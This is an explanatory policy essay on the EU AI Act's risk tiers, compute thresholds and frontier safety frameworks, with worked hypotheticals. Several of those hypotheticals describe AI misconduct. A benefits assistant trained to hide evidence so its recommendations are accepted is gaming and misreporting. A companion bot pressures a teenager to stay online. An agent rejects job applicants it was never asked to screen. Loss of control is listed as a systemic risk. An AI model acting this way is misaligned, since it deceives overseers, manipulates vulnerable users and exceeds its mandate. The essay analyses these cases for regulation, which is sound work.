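# Risk-tiered AI regulation and developers' capability-threshold policies: what they catch and what they miss

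## Four kinds of failure and two kinds of rule

Two kinds of rule now govern the most capable AI systems. A tiered law sorts AI systems or models into classes and attaches heavier duties to the classes that lawmakers consider riskier; the main example is the European Union's AI Act. In a capability-threshold policy, also called a frontier safety framework, an AI developer promises stronger safeguards once one of its models reaches a defined dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Both assume that someone can identify the dangers in advance and match precautions to them. Whether that assumption holds depends a good deal on the kind of failure.

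### The four failures

In misuse, the most familiar kind of failure, a person deliberately uses an AI system to harm others, for instance by writing malware or running a fraud. In concentration of power, AI gives a person, company or government control that others can no longer check. An unstated requirement is a condition the system had to meet to be safe or useful, but which nobody tested because nobody had written it down. Deployment drift occurs when the conditions in which a system runs grow increasingly different from those in which people assessed it.

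Two other kinds of failure are easy to confuse with these. One is ordinary malfunction, where a system fails at the job its makers built it for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice as current examples. The other is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report defines it a little more broadly, as goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. It places both under "malfunctions", a category alongside malicious use and systemic risks. Its chapter on systemic risks has sections on labour markets and human autonomy, but none on concentration of power.

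*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) groups risks differently, largely by who has bad intent. Misuse is when the user intends harm, and misalignment is when the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. Mistakes are when the system causes harm without realising it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues say that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything.

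Shah and colleagues' scheme only partly matches the four failures above. They define misuse as a user acting against the developer's intent. This would exclude a government that buys a surveillance tool and uses it against its critics as the supplier expected, though the simpler definition of misuse as deliberate harm to others covers that case. Concentration of power has no exact place in the scheme either. The closest category is structural risks, which they define as harms that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. But some seizures of power are the work of one person. Their paper also leaves out structural risks, because these often call for new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address.

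The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters because work on one can make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future AI systems with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks if misaligned, and would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people if aligned. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, although in principle some approaches to alignment would not. Their claim about catastrophe concerns systems that do not yet exist, but the underlying point applies to existing models too, because a model that faithfully does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user unless something else stops it.

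### Specification, surroundings and requirement

A more exact way to tell the failures apart comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for before anyone builds it. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" sets out what it takes to finish that work. In her account of the work, Zave writes that when it comes to requirements, "the environment is not the most important thing--it ...". The environment is the part of the real world that a project concerns, and the machine is the computer system that engineers will build and connect to it.

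The framework rests on three sorts of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from the 1997 paper, defines roughly as follows:

- The requirement, R, describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine.
- The domain assumptions, K, describe the environment as it is with or without the machine.
- The specification, S, describes what the machine has to do, in terms that engineers can implement directly.

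Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, writes the relation between them in this form:

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol in the middle means that one can prove what is on its right from what is on its left. Other authors write D or E in place of K. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021) reads the formula as meaning that if the surroundings behave as described and the machine meets its specification, then the requirement holds. A system is adequate in this sense when K and S together entail R, but even a perfect S does not guarantee R if K is false.

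In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply the relation to machine learning, using automatic braking as their example. The requirement is that the car avoids hitting pedestrians. The specification is that a trained model detects pedestrians and a conventional controller applies the brakes, assuming the pedestrians are visible. They generated scenarios in a driving simulator, varying the pedestrian's size, clothing and crossing direction, and the weather. The car failed to brake properly in some scenarios with children, who look small to the camera, in some with people crossing from left to right, and in some with bad weather. Bennaceur and colleagues treated extreme fog separately, as a sign that nobody had properly fixed the limits of the assumptions.

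Each such failure, they write, is evidence that the assumptions are incomplete, that the requirements are underspecified or unrealistic, or that the specification does not deliver the requirements. They add two cautions that matter a great deal for AI. First, the specification S of a learned system is unclear, because the system's behaviour comes from data and nobody wrote it out. Second, this kind of search covers only the features of the world that somebody thought to put into the scenarios, so they do not claim it is complete.

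Neither Zave and Jackson nor Bennaceur and colleagues use the relation to sort out misuse or power. Its application to the four failures, and to their two neighbours, is new here:

| Failure | What goes wrong with K, S or R | Whose bad intent |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user turns S against other people's requirements | The user's |
| Concentration of power | R holds for whoever controls the system, and nothing limits who that is | Possibly nobody's |
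| Unstated requirement | R is incomplete | Nobody's |
| Deployment drift | K stops being true, or someone changes S | Usually nobody's |
| Ordinary malfunction | The machine does not do what S prescribes | Nobody's |
| Misalignment | The machine departs from S in pursuit of an aim its developers did not intend | The system's, in a loose sense |

Unstated requirements and drift follow directly from the relation, but to explain misuse and concentration of power we also have to ask whose requirement R is. In the Waterloo glossary, a requirement expresses the customer's desires. The formula includes bystanders or voters only if the customer chooses to include them, so a system that serves a tyrant well can be fully adequate in Zave and Jackson's sense.

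Misuse is better kept separate from unmet requirements, although adding a line to R, such as "nobody can use the system to harm others", would formally cover it. K would then have to describe an adversary who studies S and adapts to it, which is much harder to get right than the width of a road. The separation is also useful in practice, because engineers can begin to build and test for an unstated requirement once somebody notices it, whereas a person intent on misuse already knows the rule.

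### One assistant, four failures

Suppose a public authority uses an AI assistant to judge claims for housing benefit. A company built the assistant on a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many tasks and be used in many products. The authority requires that each claimant get a correct decision under the eligibility rules within ten working days. By its specification, the assistant reads the form and attached papers, compares them with the rules, and sends a caseworker a recommendation with reasons. It recommends refusal if papers are still missing on the tenth day. It also answers caseworkers' questions about the files. Everyone assumes that the rulebook loaded into the assistant is the one in force and that caseworkers read each recommendation before they sign it.

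If the assistant mistakes a yearly income for a monthly one and recommends refusal, that is ordinary malfunction, and a test on old claims with known answers would probably catch it. It would be misalignment if the developer rewarded the model in training whenever caseworkers accepted its recommendations, and the model learned to omit from its summaries any evidence that might make them hesitate. Nobody would have asked for these omissions, and a test that counts accepted recommendations would show them as a success.

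Suppose a claimant spends three weeks in hospital and cannot answer the letter about a missing rent receipt. On day ten the assistant recommends refusal, the caseworker agrees, and the claimant loses the flat. The assistant did what S prescribes and met every written requirement, but nobody had written a requirement that a person who is unable to reply must not lose a home over a missing receipt. One could also locate the fault in K, which contains a tacit assumption that claimants can answer letters, and the relation does not always settle which description is right. Bennaceur and colleagues allow for this in their method, where engineers may respond to a failure by changing the specification, refining the requirement, or stating the assumptions under which the system is fit to run.

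A vague requirement can do the same damage as an unstated one, even though the paperwork looks complete. The authority's contract may have told the supplier to treat claimants fairly. Chopra uses almost the same sentence, about handling requests fairly, as an example of a vague requirement, because nobody can tell by observation whether the system has satisfied or violated it. He argues that an engineer can pick any interpretation of such a phrase and build to that, and so takes a decision that belongs to the people who set the requirement. The supplier may then take "fairly" to mean equal error rates between men and women, which it can measure, and the hospital patient is no better off.

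Drift can have several causes. In April the legislature raises the income limit, but the assistant's rulebook stays the same. Caseworkers who read every recommendation during the trial stop reading them after a year of mostly sound ones. Bengio and colleagues call the tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny automation bias. In both cases K has become false although the assistant has not changed. Drift can also occur when the supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one, which changes S while the assessment still describes the old model.

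An example of misuse would be a caseworker who asks the assistant to search recent claims for a former partner who moved away to escape him. It returns her new address in seconds. The assistant is meant to search the files, so the fault lies in what he wants and in the lack of any safeguard to stop him.

Concentration of power takes longer to see. Before the authority had the assistant, an order to turn down claimants from districts that vote for the opposition would have needed several thousand caseworkers to carry it out, any of whom could refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. With the assistant, a minister's office that controls its instructions can get much the same result by changing a line of text, and the assistant gives plausible reasons for each refusal. Such an order would also be misuse, but power is already concentrated once nobody outside that office can inspect or reverse the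 instructions, even if the minister is scrupulous.

### Legal duty and company promise

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, after three years of drafting. Kaminski and Selbst (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe its core as product-safety law, like the EU's existing rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under such law, a product must pass an assessment before it goes on sale, and authorities monitor the market afterwards. The Act assigns most systems to a tier by intended purpose, which is the use the provider states. Its main duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and places it on the market, and on the deployer, who uses it professionally. In the benefits case, the company is the provider and the authority is the deployer. Lawmakers wrote separate provisions for general-purpose AI models after ChatGPT came out midway through the drafting.

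Capability-threshold policies began a year earlier. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies by December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds in the strict sense. Under these, the developer tests its models for listed abilities, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and tightens its safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. Such a policy would cover the benefits assistant only through its underlying model, and none of the common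 thresholds concerns refusing housing benefit.

A legal duty binds every provider and deployer within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and public authorities can enforce it. A company's policy primarily binds the company that wrote it. All twelve policies that METR examined include a procedure for updating them. There is a serious case for letting companies revise their policies, since developers learn more about the risks as they test and a fixed text would soon be out of date, but this also allows a company to lower its own standard. A legal duty does not always give an injured person much recourse, either. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act contains no individual right of redress, so a claimant must seek a remedy for a violated right under other laws.

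The two kinds of rule have started to overlap, because a California law and a European code now call for thresholds that developers write themselves. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, found that AI risk management was still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. In Europe, the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives providers of general-purpose AI models a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's duties. It commits signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do.

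## Sorting AI systems by intended use

The EU AI Act classifies a product like the housing-benefit assistant mainly by what its provider says it is for. In July 2026, a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI made the first formal amendments to the Act since its adoption in June 2024, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording of its articles.

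The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The articles themselves work more like a series of questions:

1. Does Article 5 ban the practice? If so, the ban covers supplying the system, using it, or both.
2. Is the system a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, or does its intended purpose appear in the list in Annex III? If so, it is high-risk under Article 6.
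3. If the purpose is on the list, does the system nonetheless pose no significant risk? If so, Article 6(3) exempts it from the high-risk duties.
4. Does the system talk to people, generate content, or infer emotions or personal traits from biometric data? If so, Article 50 requires some form of disclosure, whether or not the system is high-risk.
5. If none of this applies, the Act imposes no specific duty. Providers and deployers only have to support their staff's understanding of AI, a general duty that the Omnibus weakened.

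A system can be in more than one class. A chatbot that interviews job applicants must meet the high-risk requirements and also disclose that it is an AI. The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes.

### Bans, regulated products and listed uses

Article 5(1) now lists ten bans, eight of which have applied since February 2025. Those eight cover harmful manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting crime from a person's profile alone, building facial-recognition databases by untargeted scraping, inferring emotions at work or in education, inferring traits such as race or political opinions from biometric data, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. Some have exceptions. For example, police may use real-time identification to search for an abduction victim if national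 law allows it and a court or an independent authority agrees. The Omnibus added the other two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers realistic intimate or sexual material depicting identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through existing product-safety law. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products listed in Annex I, or safety components of those products, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. Annex I includes toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act's requirements do not apply directly to AI in cars, aircraft and trains, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the laws for those sectors.

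The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The entries are quite specific and include grading students, filtering job applications, setting credit scores and ranking emergency calls. The benefits assistant comes under point 5(a), which covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits.

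Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must be intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a person has already done, detect patterns in past decisions (without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews the matter), or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing used to evaluate aspects of a person, such as economic situation or performance at work.

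The provider makes this judgement itself. It must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database before release, and a national authority can ask to see the reasons, but the article does not require prior approval. The supplier of the benefits assistant might argue that its product only does preparatory work, since a caseworker signs every decision. This argument would be weak, because a recommendation to refuse is likely to influence the outcome, and weighing up a claimant's finances looks much like profiling. A supplier would have a much stronger case for a tool that only sorted the attachments into payslips and rent receipts. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines and examples on such questions. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the guidelines were still in draft when the final text of the Omnibus came out in July.

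### Duties, fines and dates

Once a system is high-risk, these are the main duties:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage foreseeable risks throughout the system's life. |
| 10 | Provider | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. |
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date. |
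| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically. |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it. |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. |
| 17 | Provider | Run a documented quality-management system. |
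| 43, 47–49 | Provider | Complete a conformity assessment before release, declare conformity, affix the CE mark and, for most listed uses, register the system. |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. |

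The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those in Article 50, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies instead. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, so the authority that runs the benefits assistant might face a much smaller fine than its supplier, or none.

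The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Its recitals state that late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The transparency duties kept their date of 2 August 2026, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out, although generators already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. In October 2026, therefore, the eight older bans and most of the disclosure duties apply, but nobody has to meet the high-risk requirements yet.

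Some systems will be exempt from those requirements for longer. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the requirements take effect has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If the benefits authority installed its assistant in autumn 2026, claimants could wait almost four years for the protections in the table.

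### Why intended purpose decides

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of its use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements all count as evidence of that purpose. A company that promotes its product to recruiters therefore cannot easily exclude recruitment from the intended purpose by ruling it out in the manual.

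Nearly every entry in Annex III contains the words "intended to be used", and the provider's duties also depend on the intended purpose. The provider has to choose data that suit that purpose and test the system against metrics appropriate to it. Article 3(18) defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. In requirements engineering terms, a statement of purpose supplies the requirement and some of the assumptions about the system's environment, and the assessors then check the system against them.

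The EU's limited powers help explain why lawmakers built the Act on product-safety law. Kaminski and Selbst note that the EU can act only where its treaties allow, and that the Act belongs to a wider body of product rules that lawmakers justify as regulation of the internal market. This approach suits many products well. A lift, for example, has a maker, a date of sale and an obvious purpose, so an inspector can test it before anyone rides in it.

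AI systems fit the pattern less well. Kaminski and Selbst point to the consequences of treating them as products rather than bureaucratic processes. The benefits assistant is a product, but whether a claimant loses a flat also depends on deadlines, workloads and whether caseworkers read what they sign. The deployer's duties in Articles 26 and 27 cover some of this, but the conformity assessment concerns the system the company supplies.

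The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system must consider such misuse in its risk management, instructions and oversight measures. But Article 6 does not mention foreseeable misuse, so it will not normally make a system high-risk.

In a few places, what a system does matters more than what its provider intended. Under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component even if the provider sells it as a convenience. The ban on manipulation covers systems that distort people's behaviour as well as those intended to do so.

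The two new bans go beyond intended purpose. They cover providers of image generators intended for making the forbidden material, and also providers whose generators lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification. The recitals cite "nudification" apps as a reason for the change. Such apps have an obvious purpose, but a test of intended purpose alone would miss a general image tool that can produce the same pictures even though its maker never mentions nudity.

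### A chatbot, a companion and an agent

Suppose an employer pastes two hundred CVs into a chatbot sold only as a general assistant and asks for a ranking. Evaluating candidates is a listed use under point 4(a) of Annex III, and it would normally involve profiling, in which case the exemption in Article 6(3) is not available. If the chatbot's provider had advertised it to recruiters, the provider would have had to treat it as high-risk from the start.

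Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. The employer would then have to write the technical documentation, arrange the conformity assessment and meet the provider's other duties. The chatbot company would no longer be the provider of that specific system, but would have to share documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing.

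The company can avoid this duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that customers are not to change its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out. Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on such information, and it is not obvious how the two rules interact.

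It is also unclear whether the employer has modified the system's intended purpose. By definition, that purpose is the one the provider sets out in its own materials, and typing a prompt does not change them. On that reading, the employer has only misused a system that is not high-risk, and nobody owes the applicants any of the high-risk duties. On another reading, putting a system to a listed use gives it a new purpose. This seems closer to the aim of Article 25, especially if the employer saves the prompt as a "CV ranker" and tells its staff to use it. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 25, which could settle the point. Even if the guidelines adopted the second reading, many small employers would probably not suspect that they had become AI providers.

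A text-based companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner, is not normally high-risk because none of the eight areas in Annex III covers friendship. Article 50 requires the provider to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. These measures do little for a lonely person who already knows the companion is software and talks to it for six hours a day.

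The bans may apply in serious cases. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where the system materially distorts a person's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An AI companion that begs a fourteen-year-old every night not to log off might well meet this test. It would be much harder to ban one that is merely very agreeable, and if the ban does not apply, the Act requires little beyond disclosure.

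A small design change can put an AI companion in the high-risk class. Annex III lists emotion recognition, but Article 3(39) limits the term to inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A companion designed to detect sadness in the user's voice or face therefore falls under this listing, while one that detects it in typed messages does not, even though the user could be equally dependent on either.

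The hardest AI systems to sort by intended use are agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as email and a browser. Suppose a café owner tells an agent to get the café fully staffed by June. The agent writes an advert, reads the applications and rejects most of them. The owner never asked it to screen applicants, and its provider described it only as a general assistant.

Here the agent chose the listed use, but Article 25 assigns a provider's duties only to people and organisations. The duties would most likely fall to the owner, since the agent works under the owner's authority. But the owner's instruction did not mention screening, so it is hard to argue that the owner modified the intended purpose. Timing is also a problem, because the provider has to classify a high-risk system and complete its assessment before release, while an agent may take on several new purposes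 in a day.

The agent's provider could declare that its product is intended for every lawful purpose, including the listed ones. The provider would then have to meet the high-risk requirements in all eight areas and test the agent against measures suited to each use. This is hardly practical, so the provider has a strong incentive to exclude the listed uses in its terms. The exclusion would be more convincing if the agent refused to screen applicants, but Article 6 does not expressly require this. Separate rules cover the general-purpose model the agent runs on, and they do not depend on a particular use.

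### A list of uses and a measure of risk

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the Act does not require anyone to estimate either for a particular system before Annex III makes it high-risk. Ebers (2024) makes a similar criticism in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He supports risk-based regulation but argues that important provisions of the Act do not follow it. He objects that the Act lacks a risk-benefit analysis, relies on limited empirical evidence, and mostly assigns systems to classes from the top down rather than case by case. He thinks this over-regulates some areas and under-regulates others. The Computer & Communications Industry Association supported his research, which he describes as independent.

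Entries that support him are easy to find. A bakery that filters ten job applications and a platform that filters ten million both come under point 4(a). The list includes pricing life and health insurance but not home insurance. The objection about benefits is only partly right. Article 7(2) requires the Commission to consider the size and likelihood of a use's benefits when deciding whether to add it to Annex III. But this applies to whole categories of use, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by showing that its own system is very beneficial.

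The main argument for a list is legal certainty. A company needs to know its duties before it builds a product, and it can look up a use in an annex. If the class depended on an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, the provider would have a reason to make that estimate low, and a regulator might lack the data to make its own until the system had already harmed people. Ebers himself accepts that risk-based regulation arguably works best on quantifiable problems, and that many harms are not quantifiable or involve hidden policy choices. A wrongful refusal of asylum, for example, is hard to quantify, but lawmakers who put asylum decisions on a list at least make their choice openly.

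Sorting by intended use gives providers only limited certainty, though. Lawmakers rewrote the definition of a safety component in 2026 because, according to the Omnibus recitals, the old one was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified.

Defenders can also reply that a list is easy to amend. Kaminski and Selbst note that lawmakers put details in annexes partly to make them easier to update. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses within the eight existing areas if their risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. The Commission must also review the list every year. It could add a new kind of recruitment tool, but companion chatbots in general would probably need a new area, and therefore new legislation. The Omnibus shows that such legislation is possible, although its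 two new bans will take effect about two and a half years after lawmakers adopted the original Act.

Ebers thinks guidelines, delegated acts, codes of practice and technical standards can repair the Act's faults. More precise classification would probably help the bakery, but it would do less for the café's applicants. He wants the law to regulate the risks of applications rather than the technology, and he considers the Act's separate category for general-purpose models inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. But even with more precise classification, a regulator has to know what an application is before judging it, and nobody knows that when a company sells a general agent.

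## Sorting models by training compute and capability

A company that sells a general agent often cannot say what its customers will do with it, but the company that trained the underlying model knows roughly how much computation the training took. The EU AI Act's second scheme covers general-purpose AI models rather than finished products, and uses training compute to sort them by capability, whatever their use. Both schemes can apply to one product. The housing-benefit assistant is high-risk because of how the authority uses it, and the developer of the underlying model may have separate duties based on the model's capabilities.

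Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, such as giving documentation to the companies that build on it. The heavier duties apply only to providers of models "with systemic risk".

### What counts as systemic risk

The scheme rests on two definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk must meet three conditions:

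- It is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the companies that build on a model and on to their customers.

The first condition requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which excludes many harms. Suppose forty housing authorities use assistants built on the same model, and all forty wrongly refuse claimants who are in hospital. The error has spread at scale and may well infringe people's rights, but it probably doesn't meet the condition because a much weaker model could make the same mistake.

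High-impact capabilities are defined by how a model compares with other models, not by how dangerous it is. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent may no longer match the most advanced models a year later, but it is just as dangerous. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls the definition recursive for this reason.

A model's rank is also hard to establish before anyone has tested it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which contains the classification rule, therefore adds a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, regardless of how long the training took.

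### Working out the number

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. The factor of six is approximate. Each token requires about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters.

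A model of 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes out below the line:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

One of 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens comes out almost four times above it:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

These are roughly the figures for two of the Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. The smaller model would have crossed the threshold if it had been trained on about 24 trillion tokens. Any model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses it if it has more than about 111 billion parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

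The formula covers a single training run, but the legal total includes more. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, counts all computation meant to improve the model before deployment. This includes the first large training run, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. A model estimated at 9 × 10^24 with the formula could therefore still exceed the threshold.

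### Notifying, contesting and designating

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it, whichever is earlier. The notification may therefore be due before training ends. *Recital 112*, another explanatory note, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the two weeks can start early because developers plan training runs carefully and allocate computing power in advance.

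The provider can contest the presumption by showing, in arguments submitted with its notification, that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the arguments must draw on the model's capabilities. A company might argue, for example, that its model is far weaker than the leading ones despite being trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class.

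The Commission can also put a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and the number of its business and end users. Carey objects that the Act does not make clear whether a model must meet all the criteria or how to weigh them against one another. For instance, a model with modest test scores and a huge number of users might or might not be put in the class.

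A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if new reasons have arisen. Article 52 does not expressly give this right to a provider whose model entered the class through the presumption. This matters because a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations may have been among the best in 2024 and quite ordinary by 2026, even though its training compute has not changed.

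### From legal duty to model report

Providers of models with systemic risk have four additional duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a non-profit organisation's annotated copy of the provision. They must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use;
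- record serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice fills in the detail that words such as "adequate" leave out. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a European technical standard (none exists yet) must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

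The chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which shows what a company's document under the Code could look like, repeats them. In outline, they are:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | The model makes it much easier to cause an attack or accident with such materials, or makes the result much worse. |
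| Cyber offence | The model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. |
| Harmful manipulation | The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions. |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. |

The first three mostly concern misuse, and the fourth mostly concerns misalignment. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide whether a model poses any.

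The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text, requires a signatory to first write a framework that describes its risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each tier, and its estimates of when its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. During development, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute.

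Before release it carries out a full assessment in four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. It analyses each one, using model evaluations and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing the results with its own tiers and criteria.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

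A developer might test whether its model helps novices grow a dangerous virus more than a search engine does. If it does, that result could put the model in a tier for which the framework requires filters on biological questions and stronger protection against theft. After adding these, the developer has to assess the risk again, because the filters may be easy to get around. The Code calls for a margin of safety in case the tests missed something.

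The signatory records the results in a Safety and Security Model Report and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before placing the model on the market. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, notes that the report must explain how the provider identified, analysed and reduced the risks. It must also justify the decision to release the model. The signatory does not need the Office's approval before release, although the Office has powers to intervene. Later changes can require an updated report.

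The most consequential step is deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code requires signatories to justify their tiers and criteria, but does not set the acceptable level of risk. Two developers with equally capable models could both follow the Code, and one could release its model while the other held back. But each has to give its reasons in writing to a public authority, which is more than most had to do before.

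### A higher line in American states

California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 bring regulation of the most advanced models to the state level. California and New York use nearly the same scope, and it is narrower than the EU's:

| Law | Models covered | Who has the heaviest duties | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations, unless the provider rebuts the presumption, and others that the Commission designates | Any provider of such a model | 2 August 2025 |
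| California, SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Models above 10^26 operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |

The 405-billion-parameter model above is over the European threshold but well below the American one. With the same training data, it would need more than a trillion parameters to reach 10^26 operations.

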